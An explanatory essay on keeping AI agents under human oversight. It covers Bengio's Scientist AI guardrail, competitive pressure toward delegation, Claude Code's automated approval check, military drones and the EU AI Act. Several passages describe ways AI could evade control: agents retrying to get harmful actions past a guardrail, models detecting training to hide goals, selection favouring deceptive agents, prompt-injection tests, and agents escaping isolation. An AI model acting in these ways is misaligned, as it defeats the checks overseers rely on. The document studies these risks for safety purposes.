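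They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But a network can make 10,000 errors for a single reason, such as treating gently worded messages as safe. If training tended to produce that flaw, dangerous predictors could be far more common than calculated. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training doesn't push the network towards harmful patterns, which makes such a flaw less likely but doesn't rule it out.

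### Research, safer AI and a guardrail

Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for Scientist AI. It could help scientists by suggesting which experiments would best distinguish between competing theories, and people would then carry out those experiments. In the painkiller example, the most informative trial would give the drug to people with weak kidneys, since the two theories make different predictions only for them. That trial could hurt them, so the system would need to check its suggestions for danger.

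A predictor without goals could also help researchers find out whether and how anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. An untrustworthy agent doing this research might slip a back door into the code it proposes. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to have no reason to do this, since it has no goals.

The predictor's most relevant use for oversight is as a *guardrail*, which checks another AI's proposed actions before they take effect. The predictor first identifies the plausible meanings of a safety rule. For example, a rule that patients must be "able to manage at home" might mean that they can wash and dress, or that they have someone to call at night. The predictor then estimates the chance that the proposed action would violate at least one of these meanings. If the chance is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action or refers it to a person.

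Suppose a hospital's AI agents propose 1,000 actions in a day, of which 5 would do harm, and the predictor flags 14.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a person to review | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Allowed to go ahead | 1 | 985 | 986 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

At five minutes per case, people spend 70 minutes reviewing 14 actions instead of 83 hours reviewing all 1,000. If they stop all four harmful actions they see, one of the five harms gets through. These figures are invented, but they show why the arrangement is attractive. A reviewer finds a real problem in more than a quarter of her cases, compared with one in 200 if she reviews everything, so she gets more practice and has more reason to stay alert. If a tired reviewer of all 1,000 actions would catch only three of the five harms, the guardrail is also safer than reviewing everything.

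The hospital could also use the predictor's probabilities to estimate how much risk remains. If they are accurate on average, the probabilities for the 986 actions that go ahead should add up to about 1. The hospital would then know that it is allowing roughly one harm a day, though not which action will cause it. It could also set the threshold by weighing the harm prevented against the work of reviewing. If preventing one harm is worth 500 reviews, and reviewers always stop the harmful actions they see, the hospital should review any action with more than a 1 in 500 chance of harm.

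This approach depends on the information the predictor has. The safety case concerns predictors that conceal danger and explicitly excludes honest mistakes, such as allowing a hospital discharge because nobody recorded that the patient lives alone.

Actions that are each acceptable can be dangerous in combination, so Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting total risk as well as the risk of each action. They also assume that withholding an answer or blocking an action is the safe choice. That is often true when a guardrail blocks a hospital discharge, but blocking an order for oxygen could kill the patient.

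An agent might also search for harmful actions that get through. In the example, a harmful action has a one in five chance of getting through. If an agent could make three independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. A hospital would therefore have to limit repeated attempts or treat them as a warning.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

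Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by carrying out its answers and adding each result to the next question. Tallinn described a similar loop in 2011.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025) argues that Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, so it can't follow a plan over time unless someone supplies the memory. A second copy of the system could also refuse dangerous questions or withhold dangerous answers. The paper adds that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

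These measures protect better against accidents than against misuse, because anyone who controls the software can add a memory and remove the copy that checks it. The copy may also share the original's blind spots, as Drexler warned. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, would be a good starting point for safer agents. They thus partly concede Gwern's prediction that people would want agents anyway, and use the predictor to limit them.

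### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only makes predictions can still influence events. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if depositors expect it to survive, but a 90 per cent chance if they expect it to fail and withdraw their money. A published forecast of either 5 or 90 per cent would be accurate, so something other than accuracy must determine which one the system gives, and that factor also influences whether the bank survives.

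Bengio and colleagues propose asking the predictor what would happen if its answer had no effect on the world, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. Another copy of the predictor would then judge whether releasing the answer could do harm. This prevents the predictor from choosing an answer for its effect on the future, but it can make the answer less useful. For example, a health agency about to issue an epidemic warning wants to know what will happen after people hear it.

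In the 2026 safety case, the predictor estimates the effects of releasing each possible forecast. If several would come true once released, separate software chooses among them using a rule, such as preferring the forecast with the least predicted harm. Whoever writes the rule could write a bad one, but others can inspect it and object.

### Whether the design can keep up

Scientist AI might also be less capable than agents, but Bengio and colleagues argue that it could learn from much less data. They compare it to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo could generate as many practice games as it needed from the rules. Similarly, a good world model could generate practice questions for the inference machine, whose progress would then depend mainly on computing power.

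Programmers already knew the rules of Go, but a system used in a hospital would have to learn how the hospital works, because nobody can write down its rules. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has been less successful when a system has to learn its own world model. When they wrote, researchers had tested the methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

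If Scientist AI fell behind AI agents, it would be less safe as well as less useful. A guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find dangerous actions that the guardrail can't recognise. As a short-term measure, Bengio and colleagues propose adapting existing language models to estimate risk. This would be quicker, but those models learned by imitating people, which Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

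### LawZero's progress by late 2026

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. By late 2026 it had published more theory than working technology. Its main result is the safety case, which specifies how the training data should separate facts from claims but doesn't include a finished method for preparing it. LawZero still lists tests of several central assumptions as future work.

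LawZero has also published a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on existing language models. The experimenters disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances during training, so a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. If so, a model with a hidden goal could behave well during training and differently afterwards, which is a reason to want safety arguments that don't rely only on observed behaviour.

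In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources that would be essential for training and testing core parts of Scientist AI at scale. Claims about how well the design works as a guardrail for frontier agents are therefore still mostly forecasts. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero is also researching agentic extensions of the predictor, which the current safety case doesn't cover.

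### Rules instead of a design

Scientist AI can protect people only from systems whose developers use it. Two proposals from early 2025 would instead restrict what anyone may build.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Developers could still build "Tool AI" that is very capable but lacks this combination, such as an excellent medical system that works only under supervision.

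Aguirre's firmest measure is a hard limit on the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Governments would write the limits into law, and manufacturers would build them into AI chips. He thinks this is enforceable because only a few companies make the specialised hardware. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. The law would shield developers of more limited systems from this liability. The most dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees before development.

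Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy or intelligence, but it is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable systems within the same computing limit, so governments would have to keep lowering it. The limit could also restrict Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues expect to become safer and more accurate with more computing power.

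Aguirre's rules address dangers that a disinterested predictor wouldn't remove. He argues that even AI that reliably obeys its owners could concentrate power in a few companies or provoke a war between rival states. The closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human* leaves open the possibility of building more powerful systems later, with strong safety guarantees and after a global dialogue.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw the line at how much control people give up. They describe five levels of system:

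| Level | What the AI model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output |
| Router | Which of several preset paths a program takes |
| Tool call | Which preset function to use, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, in what order, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs itself |

They would rule out only full autonomy, which they define as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent with this ability might write code that gets around the limits people have set. They think semi-autonomous systems balance risk and benefit better, but still have risks that depend on the task and on how people are involved.

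They base their argument on a review of research and products, organised around 14 values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They conclude that several kinds of risk grow as people give up control, and they find no clear benefit from full autonomy. They support these conclusions with reasoning, not with measured accident rates for each level of autonomy. They also accept that more autonomous agents could be more helpful and efficient, so the claim of no clear benefit seems too strong.

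Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people averted disaster by comparing the report with other warning systems. The case is a good argument for a human veto over nuclear weapons. But a system that launched missiles automatically after a warning wouldn't need to write any code, so it would count as a router, and a ban on full autonomy wouldn't cover it.

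Applied to particular systems, the two proposals would forbid quite different things.

| System | Aguirre | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital software that admits patients overnight | Allowed, with regulation to match the risk | Allowed if it uses only functions that people wrote |
| Agent that writes and runs its own programs | Depends on its abilities and computing power | Forbidden unless people limit what the programs can do |
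| Scientist AI that only answers questions | Allowed within the computing limits | Allowed |
| General agent more capable than people | Forbidden for now | Allowed only if people keep some control |

Programming agents are the hardest case for Mitchell and colleagues. Claude Code writes and runs new code, which puts it at the highest level of their table if read literally. Their written definition would allow it as long as its code can't exceed limits people have set. The rule would then depend on how secure those limits are. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated.

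## Competitive pressure toward delegation, 2023–2026

Aguirre argues that governments should restrict autonomous AI rather than leave the choice to developers. A simple two-company game shows why a company that wants to keep people in charge might still delegate to AI.

### Two firms and one choice

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each must decide whether people will review its AI's actions before they take effect. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars, with Firm A's first.

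| | Firm B keeps human review | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps human review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one of two rival firms delegates to autonomous AI, it saves on reviewers, works faster and takes customers from the other. If both delegate, neither gains customers from the other, lower prices use up most of the savings, and both have more accidents.

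If Firm B keeps human review, Firm A earns 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping its own. If Firm B delegates, Firm A earns 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping review. Firm A earns more by delegating in both cases, and the same is true for Firm B. Both therefore delegate and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither firm is careless or wrong about the risks.

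Liability can reverse the result. Suppose a firm that delegates expects to pay L in damages. If its rival keeps human review, the firm earns 4 − L by delegating and 3 by keeping review. If its rival delegates, the firm earns 2 − L by delegating and 1 by keeping review. Keeping review is the better choice in both cases if L is above 1.

Large damages may still amount to a small expected charge. If delegation brings a 2 per cent chance each year of a serious accident, damages must exceed $50 million for L to be above 1, which corresponds to an expected charge of $1 million a year. If victims can prove the cause only one time in five, damages must exceed $250 million. A firm worth $30 million can't pay that much, so its expected charge is at most $0.6 million a year, and it will still delegate unless the law makes it buy insurance.

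Two firms that compete for many years might also each keep human review for as long as the other does. A firm that breaks this arrangement gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so it should keep human review if it values next year's profit at more than half of this year's. But each firm has to know whether the other's reviewers read what they approve, which is hard to see from outside.

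Another assumption of the game is that human review is worth paying for. In some of the experiments on AI advice, people changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. A firm with reviewers like that might do better by delegating, regardless of what its rival did, and its customers might be better off too.

### Selection among companies and AI systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied similar reasoning to populations of companies and AI agents in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that natural selection can occur without genes as long as individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can easily meet all three conditions because companies customise them differently, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever sells.

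Hendrycks expected oversight to disappear gradually. People would check an AI's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years in which it needed no correction. Companies would give the AI vaguer goals, and later access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refused to delegate this much would lose to competitors that did.

Delegation can become more common even if no firm changes its policy. Suppose firms that delegate have 10 per cent of a market and grow by 20 per cent a year, while the others grow by 5 per cent. The delegating firms will have more than half the market after 17 years. It would take less time if other firms copied them.

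Hendrycks also thought selection would favour harmful traits in the agents themselves. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes earn more. An agent built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off than a standalone one, so it is more likely to survive.

The three conditions imply that some AI agents will spread faster than others, but not which ones. Hendrycks accepted that accuracy and usefulness help an agent spread. Deception helps only if buyers don't notice it and courts don't punish it, since an agent that gets its owner sued is a poor product. Hendrycks's best historical evidence is that developers moved from programs with rules they could inspect, such as Deep Blue, to networks that perform better but are much harder to understand. Losing that transparency did little harm in chess, though,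 and the shift doesn't show that a hospital would accept the same trade.

### Regulators under the same pressure

In the two-firm game, a court outside the competition can make delegation unprofitable. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that governments will stay outside the competition.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human work, as well as because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does most of the work, people will earn less from work and have less influence over what companies produce. Governments that rely on taxes from AI profits will also have less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to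 states funded by oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens.

In their view, companies that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, and so would countries that rely on people for defence or regulation. The two pressures can reinforce each other, because companies that profit from delegation can spend the money lobbying for weaker rules. In the game, two firms facing an expected charge of 1.5 would keep human review. If they persuaded the government to cut the charge to 0.8, both would delegate and both would be worse off than before.

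Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills before AI can fully replace human workers, because neither workers nor employers want to invest in training for a job that may soon vanish. That would weaken oversight early. If young doctors avoid emergency medicine because they expect software to take it over, a hospital may have nobody to take over if the software turns out not to be ready.

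None of this requires an AI to seek power or deceive anyone, so the argument is harder to dismiss than many accounts of AI takeover. But Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms without estimating their strength, and industries have often lobbied against safety rules and lost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for much of their work, those people would keep some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process they describe.

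### The case that careless delegation is bad business

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree that having a person approve every action usually won't last, because it removes much of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving actions without really checking them, or the company loses to a less careful competitor.

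They think companies will keep other kinds of control because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". These include audits, automatic shutdowns, limits on what a system can reach, and designs that let people reverse its actions. In terms of the game, they think the table understates the cost of careless delegation to the firm that does it. If its errors cost a delegating firm another 1.5 in repairs and lost customers, it earns 2.5 when it is the only one to delegate. That is less than the 3 it would earn with human review, so it has a reason to keep review even if no court intervenes.

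Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had the most cautious reputation among the leading companies and became the most successful. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety caused much of this difference. That is plausible, but there were only a few companies, and the result was partly due to regulators, who took away Cruise's licence, rather than to customers.

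Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies have often competed by cutting safety, including in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, but argue that these races ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. That is the condition L > 1, so they disagree with Hendrycks and Kulveit largely about whether governments will impose such costs in time.

They also give a case in which this mostly failed. Social media companies copied TikTok's heavy use of recommendation algorithms, and regulators responded slowly, partly because it is hard to show what harm an algorithm caused. A car crash has a time, a place and a victim. But if a hospital's software raised the share of patients whose treatment failed from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent, it would harm two more patients in every thousand, and nobody could identify them. Liability would work poorly in that case even with generous damages.

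They also argue that companies will delegate important work slowly because checking AI takes time. They describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. A hospital that learns from this will test new software on its own patients before relying on it, and will still need to do so however much the software's general ability improves.

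Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study from August 2024, which found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Some of their claims about software are now out of date. They wrote that better models had not removed the need to write by hand the roughly one million lines of code around a social media recommender. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that some companies now write very little code by hand. The correction is fair, but software is unusually easy to test and repair. In medicine, Utah is still expanding AI prescribing in steps of 250 prescriptions.

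Their broader forecast, that AI would affect the labour market slowly, has done better. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* notes that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that the effect has been slow, although he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing on how easily people will stay in control. They predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that small donations are weak evidence, since people often give voluntarily, so the result is a reason to be less confident in their prediction but doesn't refute it.

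### Who approves a coding agent's actions

Programming offers the best data on delegation because developers of coding agents can measure what their users do. Claude Code used to ask for approval of every action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, most individual and team plans would default to having an automated check review each action instead. The check blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

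Anthropic reported that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93 per cent. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because an attentive user would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules let the agent run almost anything.

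Anthropic also had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. At one point in each session, the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one. Anthropic then ran the same commands through its automated check. Anthropic's published figures imply the following results.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
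|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89 per cent. Adding a person to the check would have raised detection by only about half a percentage point, to 89.6 per cent. People also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

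The testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own projects, since a mistake couldn't hurt them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that stop less often get more done. It reports that business users who adopted the new mode completed about 25 per cent more batches of code changes, though they may have differed from other users in other ways.

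Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in the new mode. These rates cover only flagged sessions, and users may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work.

Even with those reservations, the experiment suggests that Claude Code's users gave up very little protection when they stopped approving each command, whereas the game's bad outcome depends on firms dropping a check that worked. The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who had predicted that human approval would become a rubber stamp and that AI would be used to judge whether another AI's actions are safe.

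Competition probably still influenced which replacement developers chose. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* gives much the same reason for automating approvals at Cursor, a rival coding tool, and OpenAI's Codex also has an automated reviewer. All three companies wanted to interrupt users less. Asking fewer but more important questions might also have achieved this. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they seem quite willing to use their judgment on important questions.

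*How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes isolating an agent's tools so that mistakes can't do much damage. Anthropic calls this safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability. An automated check takes the user almost no effort, which makes it much easier to sell.

Companies also compete on safety. Anthropic commissioned tests in which outsiders hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in the new mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against an OpenAI model with Codex's automated reviewer. Anthropic presumably published this comparison because it expects customers to care. The automated check contributed little to Claude's result, though, since only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude models with no check.

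Anthropic concluded in its February study that users also give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. According to AgentLab's summary, the longest uninterrupted sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the increase was smooth across model releases. People seem to have extended their trust gradually instead of waiting for a better model.

This gradual growth in trust fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast and Hendrycks's account of people who stop checking because nothing has gone wrong. The two differ on what happens next. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If companies keep doing that even when rivals don't, the market is rewarding caution. If they stop without evidence that the review was useless, Hendrycks has the better explanation.

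### Drones and military decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument. They compare civilian AI with nuclear power, where an accident mainly hurts the country that allowed it, and accept that nuclear weapons did lead to an arms race.

American plans show the pressure for speed. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". The command would combine the buying and use of drones and move decisions and money closer to front-line units.

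An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that such a command needs legislation, but that the memo allows the defense secretary to delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

The plan doesn't establish as much delegation as the name suggests. A pilot can still steer an unmanned drone remotely and choose every target. The command's mission, as Vincent quotes it, is about producing cheap unmanned forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and doesn't specify who approves a strike.

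Controlling large numbers of drones individually is expensive, however, because an army with 1,000 drones needs 1,000 operators on duty. If one person supervises 50 drones, the army needs only 20 operators, but each drone then gets an average of 72 seconds of attention an hour. The army could have people approve only strikes, which works as long as the strikes don't all come at once.

Annett and Giordano argue that people who are only nominally engaged pose a greater danger than autonomy itself. They report that AI used in intelligence and surveillance has already narrowed the options people see by the time any review begins. They propose requiring a human decision whenever a conflict would escalate past a set threshold, and keeping records that others can audit. They would allow more autonomy when time is short, which is also when an army facing a fast opponent has the most reason to claim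 that it can't wait for a person to decide.

The United States and China have at least agreed on a general aim. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account of the talks called for AI to stay "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described.

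Bessent's wording is ambiguous. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any" military decision and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first statement would cover a single drone's choice of target, but the second might not. A person could also be "involved" by approving a strike, by having ten seconds to cancel it, or by writing the rules a week earlier. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

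No court can charge either country for breaking an agreement to require human approval. Each country would also struggle to detect a violation, because inspectors can count missiles, but an army could remove an approval step with a software update and the drone would look the same from outside. Long-term restraint therefore works poorly between the two countries, though it might help two competing firms.

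The agreement is more believable for the largest decisions, because both countries already have a strong reason to keep people in charge of them. An AI that started a major war by mistake would be a disaster for its own side, whatever the other had done. If the expected loss from such a mistake is greater than the advantage of acting faster, each country is better off keeping a person in charge even without an agreement. A mistaken drone strike does much less harm to the attacking army. Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions rests on a similar difference in stakes.

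### Laws that require a person

A rule requiring every company to keep human oversight could in principle end the two-firm dilemma, because neither firm would have to fear that the other would drop oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most prominent rule of this kind. It covers high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients, but the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

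Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it doesn't generally require anyone to approve its actions first. The main exception is for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A hospital could therefore let its software admit patients by itself and still comply, as long as a competent person could step in.

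These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most listed uses, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Kulveit and colleagues would probably attribute the delay to competitive pressure, and the EU did want to reduce the burden on business. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, so the delay is only partial evidence for their argument.

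Ben Green, who studies algorithms and government at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. The requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and can blame the official when something goes wrong.

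Working conditions also make oversight harder. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. A hospital could satisfy a badly written oversight rule by giving one doctor 300 discharge orders to sign each night.

Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

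Baum and Laux's case for well-prepared overseers suggests the reply that badly prepared ones don't discredit oversight in general. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority. But Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because a trial in Pakistan with physicians trained to use AI suggests that training may not be enough.

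A stronger reply is that institutions can't see individual cases. Public reviewers might approve discharge software on excellent evidence, but they can't know what a doctor learns by talking to a particular patient. Removing the doctor is also risky if the institutional review never arrives, since patients would then have no safeguard at all. Green's argument therefore better supports adding institutional checks than removing the human one.

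His objection also shows why a legal duty may fail to stop a race. Suppose a law requires a person to sign every decision, but signing without reading costs almost nothing. A firm that pays for careful review still earns 1, while a rival that pays only for signatures earns close to 4. The law permits both approaches, so both firms will end up paying only for signatures.

Regulators could avoid this by measuring how many errors reviewers catch. A company would regularly insert known errors among its real cases, stop them from taking effect, and report how many its reviewers found. About 200 errors would be enough to estimate the share caught to within roughly seven percentage points. Reviewers who caught as few as Anthropic's testers did would fail any sensible standard. The company would then have to give them fewer cases, redesign the work, or show that another kind of check does better.
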